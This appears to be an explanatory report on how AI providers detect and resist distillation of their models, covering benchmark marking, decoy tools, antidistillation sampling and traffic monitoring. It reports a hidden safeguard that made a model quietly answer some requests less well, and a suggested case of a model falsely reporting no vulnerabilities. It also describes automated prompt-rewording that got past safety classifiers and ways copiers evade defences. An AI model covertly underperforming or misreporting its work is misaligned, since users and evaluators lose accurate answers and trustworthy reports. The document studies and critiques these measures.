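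The test also requires the model's predictions for the text of the question, which a chat service doesn't give, so either the examiner needs the weights or the developer has to run the test. If the suspect model divides text into different tokens from the model that reworded the questions, the examiner will have fewer tokens to score. Sander and colleagues designed the method to catch accidental training, and acknowledge that someone cheating deliberately could evade it by rewording the questions again or training only on the answers.

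*DyePack* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses only a model's answers to detect whether it trained on a benchmark's test file. Benchmark developers add some questions that contain a distinctive phrase, such as "Trust your intuition-select one!", and label them all with the same randomly chosen option, whether or not it is correct. They repeat this with several phrases, choosing an option at random for each. A model that trained on the file learns to choose a phrase's planted option when a question contains that phrase.

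For each phrase, the examiner finds the option that the model chooses most often and checks whether it matches the planted one. A model that never trained on the file has a 1/K chance of matching, where K is the number of options. With B phrases, its chance of at least m matches is

Σ C(B, i) (1/K)ⁱ (1 − 1/K)ᴮ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = m to B,

where C(B, i) is the number of ways to choose i phrases out of B. With ten options and eight phrases, the chance of seven or more matches is 8 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9 + 0.1⁸, or about 7 in 10 million. The examiner can calculate this false-positive rate without knowing anything about the model, because the planted options are random.

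Cheng and colleagues tested five open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters after one round of training on the marked files. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question, four models matched all eight phrases and the fifth matched seven. On Big-Bench-Hard, which had seven options in their version, all five matched all eight, at a false-positive rate of 0.000017%. Before this training, the models matched at most one phrase. The method also worked on open-ended questions from the Alpaca dataset, where the planted answers began with set phrases. With six phrases, it identified every trained model at a false-positive rate of at most 0.127%.

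These rates protect innocent developers, but the method may not catch a careful cheat. In the experiments, a tenth of the questions carried a mark, and most of the marked questions had wrong official answers. A developer could have a strong model answer the questions, notice which official answers are wrong, and delete those questions before training. Cheng and colleagues accept that cheats may be able to remove the marks, but argue that the extra work is a deterrent. The method also can't protect benchmarks that are already public without marks.

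### When a student learns the benchmark from its teacher

Neither method's developers tested it on a student that learns a benchmark from a teacher trained on that benchmark. Mansurov and colleagues trained students that gained points this way from answers unrelated to the benchmark. They point out that searching a student's training data for benchmark questions would not reveal the problem, because the data contains none.

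The marks are less likely to reach the student than the benchmark points are. DyePack's marks are trigger phrases, and the triggers that Mansurov and colleagues planted did not transfer through text. The marks would reach the student if the copier sent the teacher the benchmark's own questions, including the marked ones, because the teacher would give the planted answers and the student would learn them directly.

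DyePack's open-ended version has a further problem because it looks for exact phrases. Some of Mansurov and colleagues' student models learned a planted refusal from the teacher's probabilities but always reworded it, so a search for the original sentence found it in none of their answers.

Watermarked questions would probably fail for a different reason. The watermark is detected from how a model continues the text of the questions, and a student trained only on the teacher's answers doesn't learn to continue that text. The student's score could therefore be inflated without either test detecting it.

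Fresh questions avoid this problem because they test the score directly, however the model got the old answers. Sander and colleagues cite a study that tested models on new questions written in the style of GSM8K, a school maths benchmark, and found that many did significantly worse on them than on the originals. A student that has become better at that kind of question in general will do well on both sets, and its higher score then reflects a real skill.

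## What happened when providers kept the protective measure itself secret?

Google and Anthropic announced their watermarks and kept only the keys secret. Anthropic concealed two other measures more thoroughly, and both became public in 2026. One was a decoy meant to mislead copiers, which was hidden in its programming tool, Claude Code, and revealed by accident. The other was a safeguard in the model Claude Fable 5. Anthropic described this safeguard in a long technical document but designed it so that customers would not notice it in use.

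### Decoy tools in Claude Code

On March 31, 2026, Anthropic mistakenly included an internal debugging file in a routine update of Claude Code. According to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code*, the file pointed to an archive of nearly 2,000 files containing the program's full source code. Developers copied and analysed it within hours. Anthropic blamed human error in packaging the release and said no customer data was involved.

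Claude Code runs on the customer's computer and connects to a model on Anthropic's servers. The model works by calling tools, such as those for reading files or running commands, and it needs a definition of each tool to know what it can call. A copier who records these exchanges can train a student model to use tools the same way.

The blogger alex000kim described a switch in the leaked code labelled as an anti-distillation measure. When the switch is on, Claude Code adds "fake_tools" to its requests. The blogger explains that this asks the server to add definitions of nonexistent tools to the model's instructions, so that anyone recording the traffic for training collects spoiled data. Claude Code does this only in command-line sessions connected directly to Anthropic, and only if Anthropic has remotely turned on a setting.

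The leak did not include the server's code, so outsiders don't know what the fake tools looked like, whether every customer got the same ones, or how often Anthropic used them. They also don't know how the fake tools would get into the data collected by someone copying the model. A copier recording traffic on their own computer sees what the program sends and what the model answers, but not what the server adds in between. The copier would record a fake tool only if the model mentioned it or tried to call it, and honest customers would then sometimes see the model call a tool that doesn't exist.

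A fake tool with a distinctive name could also serve as a canary. If a rival's model later tried to call that tool, the rival had probably trained it on Claude Code's traffic. The blogger doesn't mention this use, only that fake tools spoil data. The rival's model would also be unlikely to learn the name unless it appeared in many answers.

Decoy tools spoil data only while the copier mistakes them for real ones. The leaked program contains the real tools, so a copier can now check any recorded tool call against that list. A new key would solve this problem for a watermark, but new decoys would not fully solve it here, because they would be missing from the list too. The blogger estimated that a serious copier could find ways around the measure after about an hour with the source code, and concluded that Anthropic's real protection was probably legal.

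### The hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with classifiers that check requests for signs of misuse. According to its launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the classifiers cover three areas: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. When a classifier flags a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and Anthropic tells the user.

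The 319-page system card, which reports the model's safety tests, described a fourth safeguard that the launch post left out. It applied to requests about developing frontier language models, such as those about training systems or AI chip design. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, quoted the original text, including the statement that "these safeguards will not be visible to the user". Fable would still answer these requests, but less effectively. Anthropic said it might do this by changing the prompt, shifting the model's internal activity in a chosen direction, or applying a small trained addition to its weights.

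Anthropic's terms already banned using Claude to build competing models, but the company wanted to stop developers who would ignore the terms. It was concerned about helping companies without comparable safeguards develop powerful models faster.

Anthropic estimated that the hidden safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The affected share of those organisations' own requests could be much larger. It would have been around 30% if each sent an average amount of traffic, and about 3% if each sent ten times the average.

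Researchers and developers objected within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, calling the policy "appalling", and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, calling it "secret sabotage". *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Anthropic backed down on June 10, saying that flagged requests would visibly go to Opus 4.8 and that developers using its API would receive a reason for each refusal. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) records the change in a revision dated June 11.

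The reversal addressed only some of the objections, because Anthropic made the restriction visible but kept it in place. Jeremy Howard of the research group fast.ai had objected to the restriction itself, because Anthropic could still use its best model for frontier research while denying that use to others.

### Were the distillation safeguards hidden too?

Some news outlets reported that Anthropic had also hidden its safeguards against distillation. WinBuzzer (2026) wrote that suspected distillation requests would now go visibly to Opus 4.8 "instead of silently changing answers", and TechBriefly (2026) cited the system card as its source for the silent changes.

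Both accounts are wrong about what Anthropic announced. The original system card, as Willison quotes it, contrasts the hidden safeguard with those for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. In its launch post, Anthropic promised to tell users whenever a distillation request went to Opus 4.8. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) described the handover correctly the same day. The confusion is understandable, since the hidden safeguard and the distillation safeguard are both aimed at competitors, and Anthropic had built a hidden measure against distillation into Claude Code a few months earlier.

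### Why a provider might hide a safeguard

When a safeguard is visible, a copier can see which requests to change. The blogger thezvi writes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that this gives everyone an oracle, because people can reword a request until the notice stops appearing. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) gives the example of boundary-point jailbreaking, an automated attack published by the UK's AI Security Institute. The attack found ways past Anthropic's classifiers by repeatedly altering prompts and checking whether they were still flagged.

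Without a notice, an attacker has to judge whether the answers have got worse. Suppose that Fable normally completes 80% of a set of programming tasks and a hidden safeguard lowers this to 70%. Telling the two rates apart with reasonable confidence takes about 300 tasks at each rate, whereas a visible notice reveals the safeguard after one request. Testing 50 different wordings would therefore take about 15,000 graded tasks instead of 50. Large copying campaigns could run that many, but it would slow them down.

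The attacker also needs normal answers for comparison. If a provider weakens its answers only for suspected accounts, an attacker with thousands of accounts can send the same tasks from another one. Fable's safeguard depended on the subject of the request, so every account would have received weakened answers on that subject. Commenters on *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* disagreed about how well this would hide the safeguard. One expected Chinese developers to recognise the pattern after a few hours of study. Another doubted that someone who had never seen Fable's full ability in AI research could easily spot the weakened version. Neither had evidence, but an attacker could at least compare Fable with an older model and would have reason to be suspicious if Fable beat Opus 4.8 at everything except training infrastructure.

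It may also be hard to weaken a model without leaving obvious signs. According to the revised system card, early prototypes of the hidden safeguard made the model's reasoning fail repeatedly. The version Anthropic launched did not increase apparent distress, which the company had been tracking for the model's welfare, but that doesn't show whether customers could have noticed the change.

In the statement announcing the reversal, which thezvi reproduces, Anthropic said it had hidden the safeguard so it could release the model quickly with few false positives. People can probe a visible safeguard, the company explained, so it has to be robust, and that takes time. A hidden one can cover a narrower range of requests. Anthropic called its choice "the wrong tradeoff" and warned that visible safeguards would wrongly flag more requests while it improved the classifiers.

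*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* objects that if hiding a safeguard makes it harder to evade, Anthropic had at least as much reason to hide its safeguards against cyberattacks and biological weapons. For example, Fable could have pretended to search a program for vulnerabilities and reported that it found none. Anthropic's statement doesn't explain why the company treated AI development differently.

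The subtle alterations that the NSA, CISA and FBI recommended in September 2026 would affect only suspected copiers, while Fable's safeguard applied to anyone who asked about certain subjects. This makes the government's version easier to defend if companies can identify copiers accurately. It is also easier to detect, because a copier can compare the responses that different accounts receive.

### What concealment costs honest users

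Users can't report a safeguard's mistakes if they don't know it was applied. After the reversal, one commenter on *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* described asking Fable to check and correct the mathematics in a machine-learning paper. The request went to Opus 4.8 instead, and the answer was good enough that the commenter wouldn't have known without the notice. Customers can now appeal such decisions, and Anthropic can use the appeals to improve its classifiers. If the safeguard were hidden, Anthropic could also widen its scope without anyone outside the company noticing.

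A secret safeguard can also make customers suspect interference in many requests it did not affect. If Fable gave poor answers to 5% of requests for ordinary reasons, 10,000 requests would produce about 500 poor answers, while the safeguard would have affected only about three requests at Anthropic's estimated rate. Customers could not rule out deliberate interference for any of the 500. For this reason, thezvi argues that a visible safeguard would be less disruptive even if it affected ten times as many requests. The customer would know what had happened and would still get an answer from Opus 4.8.

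Safety researchers were particularly exposed because much of their work resembles frontier development: they train models, alter them and study their internal workings. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* describes researchers who could not tell whether their projects would set off the safeguard, so they were very reluctant to use Fable. This reluctance was harmful even if the safeguard would never have affected them.

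Hidden changes also distort evaluations. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of programming tasks, Fable scored 84.3%, and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, scored 88.0%. Anthropic reported that Fable switched to Opus 4.8 in 20.9% of its trials, which likely explains the gap. If the safeguard had been hidden, an outside tester would have seen only the lower score and might have concluded that the model was worse at programming. Someone testing for dangerous abilities could likewise underestimate what the model can do once a user gets around the safeguard.

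### What computer security has learned about secrecy

Computer security has a long history of arguments like these. In *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”*, Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) accept that hiding how a system works can make it harder to attack, if its designers have already built in the best protection they can. They object to obscurity as the main protection because it creates a false sense of security. Secrecy also keeps outsiders from finding and reporting flaws. For example, companies that published user data trusted anonymization until researchers identified people in data from AOL and Netflix.

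By this standard, the decoy tools were reasonable as an extra layer of protection. Anthropic also searches its account and traffic records for copiers, and this still works now that the decoys are public. A company that relied only on the decoys would have lost its protection in a day.

Fable's safeguard depended on a narrower secret. Anthropic had published the policy and the kinds of method it might use, and concealed only which answers it had weakened. A copier who read the system card would still have had to identify those answers. The safeguard ended because customers objected to the policy, so a provider can lose a hidden measure even when nobody defeats it technically.

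Hall and colleagues do not call for publishing everything at once. Security researchers who find a flaw usually tell the developer privately and publish later. A provider could adapt this practice by immediately telling outside evaluators which answers it had altered, and telling customers some weeks later. Evaluations would then be reliable, and a copier would learn of the change only after collecting a lot of weakened data. But honest customers might already have acted on bad answers by then, which makes the delay hard to justify for anything important.

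Hall and colleagues also identify a problem in AI that has no good parallel in security. Developers often train and test models against a proxy for what they want, and publishing the proxy can make it easier to game. This applies to held-out test questions and to classifiers, because someone who knows exactly what a classifier flags can write requests that fall just outside it. That is a good reason to keep the classifier's rule secret, but a weaker reason to hide its decisions from the people they affect. Each visible decision reveals a little about the rule, so the provider has to keep improving the classifier as attackers learn its limits.

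## Do defences that make copying harder hold up?

Published defences can make copying slower and more expensive, but none has reliably stopped a copier who adapts to it. Some alter the teacher model's answers so that a student model learns less from them. Others withhold information, such as the teacher's full reasoning, or try to detect and block the copier.

### Altering the teacher's answers

*Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) changes how a teacher picks its words, favouring those that would make a student worse at a chosen task. Xu and colleagues later adapted this method into their fingerprint. Both methods use a small proxy model in place of the copier's unknown student.

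Let θ be the proxy's weights, p(t) the probability that the proxy gives to token t, and ℓ(θ) its loss on a set of test problems, which is higher the worse it does. One small training step of size η on token t changes the loss by

Δ(t) = ℓ(θ + η∇log p(t)) − ℓ(θ).

If Δ(t) is positive, learning from t would harm the proxy. The teacher picks each token with a probability proportional to

exp(log p_T(t)/τ + λΔ(t)),

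where p_T(t) is the teacher's own probability, τ is the temperature and λ sets the strength of the defence. If λΔ is 0.7 for one word and 0 for another, the first word's odds against the second double.

Computing Δ directly would take a training step and a full set of test problems for every token in the vocabulary, at every position in the answer. Savani and colleagues avoid this with a shortcut. For small steps, Δ(t) is proportional to the overlap between two gradients, and the provider can estimate that overlap by moving along either one. It therefore makes a slightly damaged copy of the proxy, by moving the weights a small distance ε in the direction that raises the loss, and computes

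[log p(t; θ + ε∇ℓ) − log p(t; θ)] / ε.

A token scores high if the damaged copy assigns it a higher probability than the original proxy does. Two runs of the proxy give the scores for the whole vocabulary.

Savani and colleagues tested this with a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek teacher, a Qwen proxy and a Llama student. On GSM8K, a school maths benchmark, the teacher could still solve 70% of problems while training on its answers made the student worse than before distillation. Raising the temperature, a cruder way to spoil the answers, harmed the student as much only when it reduced the teacher's accuracy to 20%.

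Users would notice the defence at its stronger settings. With the teacher at 82% accuracy, one sample solution read normally until the end, where the teacher twice called the person in the problem "Stingy Betty". In another sample, at 71% accuracy, the teacher began by repeating the word "fiber" and declined to help with sales calculations, then solved the problem correctly.

### How much the copier can do

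Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, argue that nobody can judge whether such a defence works without specifying what the copier can do. They describe a copier by the number of queries (Q), the number of different prompts (D), and the features of the service, such as whether it reveals probabilities. Earlier tests mostly assumed that the copier sends each prompt once and trains on whatever comes back.

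A repeat of the GSM8K experiment used 5,231 prompts, at settings where the teacher kept at least 70% accuracy. Deleting repetitive passages from the teacher's answers, which required no extra queries or knowledge of the defence, raised the student's accuracy above its undistilled level at every setting. The original test had therefore overstated the protection.

Extra queries also helped, because the copier could ask again when an answer was wrong. With twice as many queries as prompts, students recovered almost all of their accuracy at the three weakest settings. Honest customers who need correct answers also have to retry, so Libon and colleagues suggest allowing the copier at least as many tries. If a defended model solves a problem 70% of the time, getting a correct answer takes about 1.4 tries on average. But retrying depends on knowing which answers are wrong, which is easy in school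 maths and much harder for an essay or a design.

Some providers let customers write the start of the model's answer, and supplying a single fixed opening word raised the students' accuracy by about another five percentage points. Anthropic removed this feature from Claude starting with Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, but DeepSeek still offers it.

Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, gave the copier no extra queries. Their adaptive student gives more weight to the answers that help it most, whereas a passive student weights all answers equally. At each training step, the adaptive student measures how much learning from an answer would reduce its loss on a separate set of problems. If v is this reduction, the answer's weight is proportional to exp(ηv), where η controls how selective the student is.

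They also derived a cheaper defence, Product-of-Experts, from the same analysis. The teacher and the proxy each give a probability to every token, and the service samples in proportion to

p_T(t)^(1−γ) × p_S(t)^γ,

where p_S is the proxy's probability and γ sets the strength. This suppresses words that the teacher likes much more than the proxy does, since those are likely to carry what the student lacks. Suppose the teacher gives one word 80% and another 20%, and the proxy gives the reverse. With γ = 0.65, the teacher's favourite falls to about 40%.

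The table shows accuracy on GSM8K and on MATH, a harder set of competition problems. The last column gives the time needed to generate the answers, relative to an undefended teacher.

| | Teacher | Passive student | Adaptive student | Generation time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, no defence | 87% | 57% | 57% | 1.0 |
| GSM8K, antidistillation sampling | 82% | 34% | 52% | 2.9 |
| GSM8K, Product-of-Experts | 82% | 39% | 49% | 1.6 |
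| MATH, no defence | 62% | 15% | 15% | 1.0 |
| MATH, antidistillation sampling | 61% | 9% | 13% | 3.9 |
| MATH, Product-of-Experts | 60% | 9% | 13% | 2.3 |

On GSM8K, antidistillation sampling lowered the passive student's score by 23 points but the adaptive student's by only five, about as much as it lowered the teacher's. Reweighting did not help when the teacher had no defence, so its benefit came from undoing the damage the defence caused. Discarding answers with odd characters or long repetitions recovered much less, under three points for antidistillation sampling. Libon and colleagues did better with simple cleaning, perhaps because they cut out the bad passages and kept the rest of each answer.

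The defence is also sensitive to its settings. When Allouah and colleagues replaced the 3-billion-parameter proxy with a 1.5-billion-parameter one and left λ unchanged, the teacher's accuracy on GSM8K fell to 21%. They had to retune the defence to make it usable again.

### Rewriting the reasoning

A provider can also let the teacher model reason normally and alter the text afterwards. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (Ma, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to do this. One instructs a second language model to rewrite the reasoning so that it stays useful to the reader but teaches a student model less. The other uses an optimisation method to search directly for rewrites that harm the student.

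The reported results for optimised rewriting look far better than those for antidistillation sampling. According to Allouah and colleagues, it raised the teacher's GSM8K accuracy from 88.8% to 91.6%, while the student's fell from 57.7% to 8.6%. But when they examined the 5,231 rewritten examples that Ma and colleagues released, they found that the median length of the reasoning had fallen from 240 words to two, and that nearly 72% of the rewritings had five words or fewer.

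Two words are too little for a student model to learn reasoning from, or for a customer to check the work. In a separate experiment by Allouah and colleagues, the same Llama student scored only 3.4% on GSM8K after training on questions and answers without reasoning. Much of the protection in the released data therefore probably comes from removing the reasoning, which a provider could do without any optimisation.

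### Training a defence against an imaginary copier

For classifiers, *MISLEADER* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the original model with one trained to be hard to copy. Many earlier defences look for queries that don't resemble normal use, but a copier with good public data can send normal ones. *MISLEADER* instead treats every query alike.

Its objective has two levels. Write U(a, b) for the agreement between two models, from 0 to 1. The owner looks for a replacement d that maximises

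U(original, d) − λU(copy, original),

where the copy is whatever a copier would get by training on d's answers. The first term is measured on ordinary data and the second on the copier's queries. Since the owner has no access to those queries, MISLEADER uses cropped, flipped and recoloured versions of its own training images. It then alternates between training an imaginary copier and adjusting d to make that copier do worse.

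Under MISLEADER, the service runs several replacement models with different designs and averages their answers. The average should be harder for any single network to imitate, but every model must then process every query, which adds a modest amount of computation for an image classifier but a large amount for a chatbot. The copier in the training loop only imitates the outputs it receives, so the objections of Libon and colleagues apply here too. Good results against that copier would not show how well MISLEADER works against one who selects or reweights the data.

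### What happens after reinforcement learning

All these tests measured the student immediately after distillation. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) points out that a serious developer would then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the student's own correct answers. Llama-3.2-3B averaged 19.8% on three maths benchmarks after distillation alone, 24.3% after reinforcement learning alone and 30.5% after both.

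Distillation helps because reinforcement learning needs some successful attempts to learn from. A student that solves a problem once in 1,000 tries has about a 6% chance of succeeding at least once in 64 attempts. If distillation raises its success rate to 2%, that chance rises to about 73%. A student trained on poisoned answers could therefore have low accuracy and still be a useful starting point for reinforcement learning, as long as it sometimes finds the right solution.

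Javaheri and colleagues applied antidistillation sampling at three strengths, which reduced the teacher's performance by 10%, 30% and 86%. The table gives the average accuracy of the student, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on the same three benchmarks.

| | Before reinforcement learning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 24.3% | 40.3% |
| Clean answers | 38.0% | 40.6% |
| Low poisoning (teacher down 10%) | 34.9% | 40.8% |
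| Mild poisoning (teacher down 30%) | 30.7% | 41.3% |
| High poisoning (teacher down 86%) | 13.1% | 34.3% |

Low and mild poisoning initially lowered the student's score by three to seven points, but this effect disappeared after reinforcement learning. High poisoning did lasting harm to the student, but it also degraded the teacher so much that no provider could sell it. Javaheri and colleagues doubt that a provider would accept even the 10% loss.

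The averages are weaker evidence than they look, because clean distillation ended only 0.3 points above reinforcement learning alone, leaving almost no benefit for poisoning to remove. The Minerva benchmark is a better test, because clean distillation raised the final score there from 36.9% to 39.4%. Students with low and mild poisoning kept nearly all of that gain, scoring 39.3% and 39.2%.

In an experiment with Llama-3.2-3B, however, the defence appeared to work. After reinforcement learning, the student trained on clean answers averaged 27.9%, compared with 22.3% for low poisoning and 21.4% for mild poisoning. Both poisoned students did worse than the 24.3% that the model reached without distillation. Javaheri and colleagues suggest that the poisoned students may simply have had a worse teacher, but acknowledge that the defence can sometimes work.

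For antidistillation sampling, the paper's title is accurate for one of the two students tested. The criticism of earlier evaluations still holds, because the Qwen result shows that a gap measured straight after distillation can disappear. All the experiments that combined distillation with reinforcement learning used models of at most 3 billion parameters and covered only mathematics. Companies that copy models train much larger ones and mostly want coding and tool-use skills.

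### Showing summaries instead of full reasoning

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google show customers a summary of a model's reasoning and hide the full text. The summary lets customers follow how the model reached its answer without giving every step to someone trying to copy the model. Libon and colleagues note that a summary is also quicker to deliver, and it can leave out passwords or other private information that appears in the full reasoning.

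Models can still learn a good deal from summaries of another model's reasoning. Allouah and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on the visible reasoning of three commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It solved 52% to 55% of GSM8K problems, close to the 57% it reached when trained on the full reasoning of the undefended DeepSeek teacher. The benefit was smaller on MATH, where it scored 12% to 16% after training on the visible reasoning and 11% after training on questions and answers alone.

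Javaheri and colleagues went further and had a weak model expand summaries and final answers into full solutions. These had to be as useful for training as the hidden reasoning, but didn't have to match it. The teacher was an open model whose reasoning was available, so the table can compare students trained on the expanded summaries with students trained on the full reasoning.

| Llama-3.2-3B | GSM8K | Minerva | MATH500 |
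|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | 40.7% | 17.3% | 14.8% |
| Full reasoning, distillation only | 33.4% | 13.7% | 12.4% |
| Expanded summaries, distillation only | 24.0% | 10.3% | 10.4% |
| Full reasoning, then reinforcement learning | 48.7% | 23.6% | 19.4% |
| Expanded summaries, then reinforcement learning | 36.7% | 22.5% | 21.0% |
| Full reasoning, after a second round of both | 48.4% | 26.1% | 22.4% |
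| Expanded summaries, after a second round of both | 49.0% | 23.5% | 20.6% |

After one round, the two students were about equal on the harder benchmarks, Minerva and MATH500. On GSM8K, the student trained from summaries did worse than with no distillation, but a second round on harder questions made up the loss. That round also left it about two points behind the other student on the harder benchmarks, so summaries may make copying slightly less effective. When the weak model wrote solutions without seeing the summaries, the student made no lasting gains, which shows that the useful information came from the teacher.

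The results were similar for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini. Researchers have also recovered commercial models' hidden reasoning. After reinforcement learning, student models trained on expanded summaries performed about as well as those trained on the recovered reasoning.

However, these problems were easy for the teachers. Claude's hidden reasoning had a median length of 175 tokens, and a summary of a text that short can keep nearly everything. A hard programming task may take thousands of tokens of reasoning, including failed attempts that a summary would leave out. Nobody has shown how much a copier loses in that case.

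A provider could remove more information from its responses, but customers would lose that information too. Javaheri and colleagues give the example of a mathematical proof. Someone who wants the proof for research and someone who wants it as training data both need the steps, and the provider has little basis for telling from a single request which of them sent it.

### Hiding a model's dimensions

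A provider can also withhold facts about the model's design. Carlini and colleagues attacked commercial models and worked out the size of the internal list of numbers that feeds the last layer by counting how many dimensions the model's token scores fill. To prevent this, Boyle, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2026) borrowed an idea from green-list watermarks in *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* Their method uses a secret key and the model's internal state to generate noise, which it adds to the scores.

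The noise is fixed for each prompt, so a copier can't remove it by repeating the prompt and averaging the answers. It also varies between prompts, which fills extra dimensions and makes the copier's count of dimensions wrong. The noise has to depend on the whole prompt. If it depended only on the last few tokens, as in a watermark, a copier could end every prompt with the same words and get identical noise each time.

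Several simpler versions failed on Mistral-7B, an open model with 4,096 dimensions:

- Adding the same noise to every prompt changes the count by one at most.
- Multiplying the scores by random amounts badly damaged the model's output and still revealed the right number.
- Sorting the noise to match the order of the scores, to protect quality, made the noise itself reveal the number.

The version that resisted every attack tested stretches the scores with a smooth function that preserves their order, then adds random noise to a quarter of them. It reduced accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 57.8% to 56.6%. Adding the same noise without the stretching reduced it to 55.3%. However, the stretching changes the model's probabilities considerably, and the quality tests mostly depended on its top choices, so they provide little evidence about the quality of text sampled at normal temperature.

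This defence protects only a small amount of information about the model. Major providers have already removed the features that the original attack relied on, and someone who distils a model from the text it generates doesn't need to know its dimensions.

### Detecting the copier

Javaheri and colleagues conclude that altering or shortening individual responses probably can't stop distillation, and that providers should look for patterns across many requests. If 1% of an honest customer's prompts ask for complete reasoning, compared with 3% of a copier's, a single such prompt is weak evidence of copying. The campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in February averaged about 700 prompts per account. Over that many prompts, the honest customer would make about seven such requests and the copier about 21, which is more than five standard deviations above the honest average.

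A copier can respond by spreading its prompts across more accounts. With seven prompts per account, the expected numbers are 0.07 and 0.21, so most accounts of either kind would send none. The provider then has to work out which accounts belong together. Anthropic found that DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent traffic in a synchronised pattern, while Moonshot mixed different types of account, which made its campaign harder to recognise. However, the copier would need about 2.3 million accounts to make 16 million exchanges at seven per account. Anthropic has also tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, the routes that copiers most often exploited.

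There is a mathematical limit on what any monitor can learn from the traffic itself. Let d be the total variation distance between a copier's traffic and an honest customer's, which is 0 if the two have identical distributions and 1 if they never overlap. For every possible test,

detection power ≤ false-positive rate + d.

If d is 0.1, a test that wrongly flags one honest customer in 1,000 catches at most 10.1% of copiers. No test of the prompts can detect a copier who sends exactly what honest customers send. The relay that Anthropic attributed to Moonshot came close to this, because its prompts were real customers' requests.

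The computer scientist Ari Karchmer has proved a stronger limit for models that are small decision trees. If learning parity with noise, a well-studied problem in cryptography, is as hard as experts believe, a copier can learn such a model from queries that no efficient monitor can distinguish from honest ones. The proof does not cover language models or evidence from outside the prompts, such as the IP addresses and request metadata that Anthropic used to identify the companies.

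Commercial copiers have been much less careful. They want to copy particular skills, so their prompts are repetitive and concentrated on a few subjects. If they imitated ordinary use, they would collect less of what they need.

Detection also has to be fast. Javaheri and colleagues trained their student models on about 8,000 questions, which a dozen accounts could collect at the February average. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax released the model it was training, but the campaign reached over 13 million exchanges. Javaheri and colleagues believe that providers mostly recognise such campaigns in hindsight, and they see real-time detection across accounts as an important unsolved problem. Such detection could also catch copiers who use a model only to grade another model's answers, which no change to the teacher's reasoning would prevent.

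Anthropic's September 2026 threat report is consistent with that view. It describes nearly 200 million exchanges in five campaigns, up from 16 million exchanges in February. The rise could reflect more copying, better detection or both, and the count excludes any campaigns Anthropic missed. Based on the little public information available, Javaheri and colleagues think it plausible that some of these copiers rebuilt reasoning from summaries with a method much like their own.

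According to the same report, another developer tried to use Claude Fable 5 to improve its own model's cybersecurity skills, but the safeguards that stop Fable from answering such requests defeated the attempt. Refusing to answer questions on a whole subject works without identifying the copier, but it also denies answers to honest security specialists. A provider can accept that for dangerous subjects, but could hardly do so for ordinary programming, which is what most copiers want.

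## What would prove that a model was copied?

A positive watermark test shows that the suspect model's answers depend on the owner's secret key. Xu and colleagues use the null hypothesis that the suspect's output is independent of the key, and a small p-value is evidence against it. If the key has stayed secret, the dependence must have come through text that the owner's model generated, so Chang and colleagues conclude that a flagged suspect trained on that model's watermarked text.

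The result doesn't show how the developer got that text. People publish what Claude and Gemini write, and developers collect it along with the rest of the web. *SynthSentry* (2026) describes how people who assemble training data often have no record of which documents a model wrote. Companies also take in documents from partners without records of their origin. A developer can therefore train on a rival's watermarked text without having an account with the rival or knowing the text is there.

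### Telling copying from contamination

A teacher's answers picked up accidentally from the web usually make up a small share of a training set, whereas a copier's file may contain little else. With three-token contexts, Chang and colleagues' decoy-key test could not detect a share of 10% or less, so a positive result suggests a larger share, at least in the stage of training that taught the tested subject. Sander and colleagues' test can detect smaller shares in models with open weights. This makes it better at finding watermarked text, but a positive result does less to rule out accidental exposure. Even a large share doesn't prove copying, because a developer could have downloaded a published dataset made entirely of one model's answers.

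An auditor can also check whether the watermark appears in the subjects that the suspected accounts asked about. Suppose the provider's logs show that those accounts asked mostly about competition maths, and the suspect model shows the watermark there but not in general conversation. That pattern fits a targeted campaign better than contamination from the web, which covers every subject.

A provider would get stronger evidence by using a separate key only for suspected copiers' accounts. A trace of that key in a model would show that its training data included text sent to those accounts, although the account holders could have published or resold the text.

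Testing more keys also raises the chance of a false alarm. If someone tests 50 keys on a model that wasn't copied, each at a 0.1% false-positive rate, the chance of at least one false positive is about 5%. Keeping the overall rate at 0.1% would require a threshold of 0.002% for each key, and the decoy-key test would then need about 50,000 decoys instead of 999.

### An audit of 200 models

Suppose an auditor tests 200 models, 10 of which are copies, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The table compares two tests using the detection power that Chang and colleagues measured for three-token contexts, which was 45% for their own test and 1.3% for the earlier one.

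| | 45% power | 1.3% power |
|---|---|---|
| Copies flagged, on average | 4.5 | 0.13 |
| Innocent models flagged, on average | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Chance that a flagged model is a copy | 96% | 41% |
| Chance that an unflagged model is a copy | 2.8% | 4.9% |

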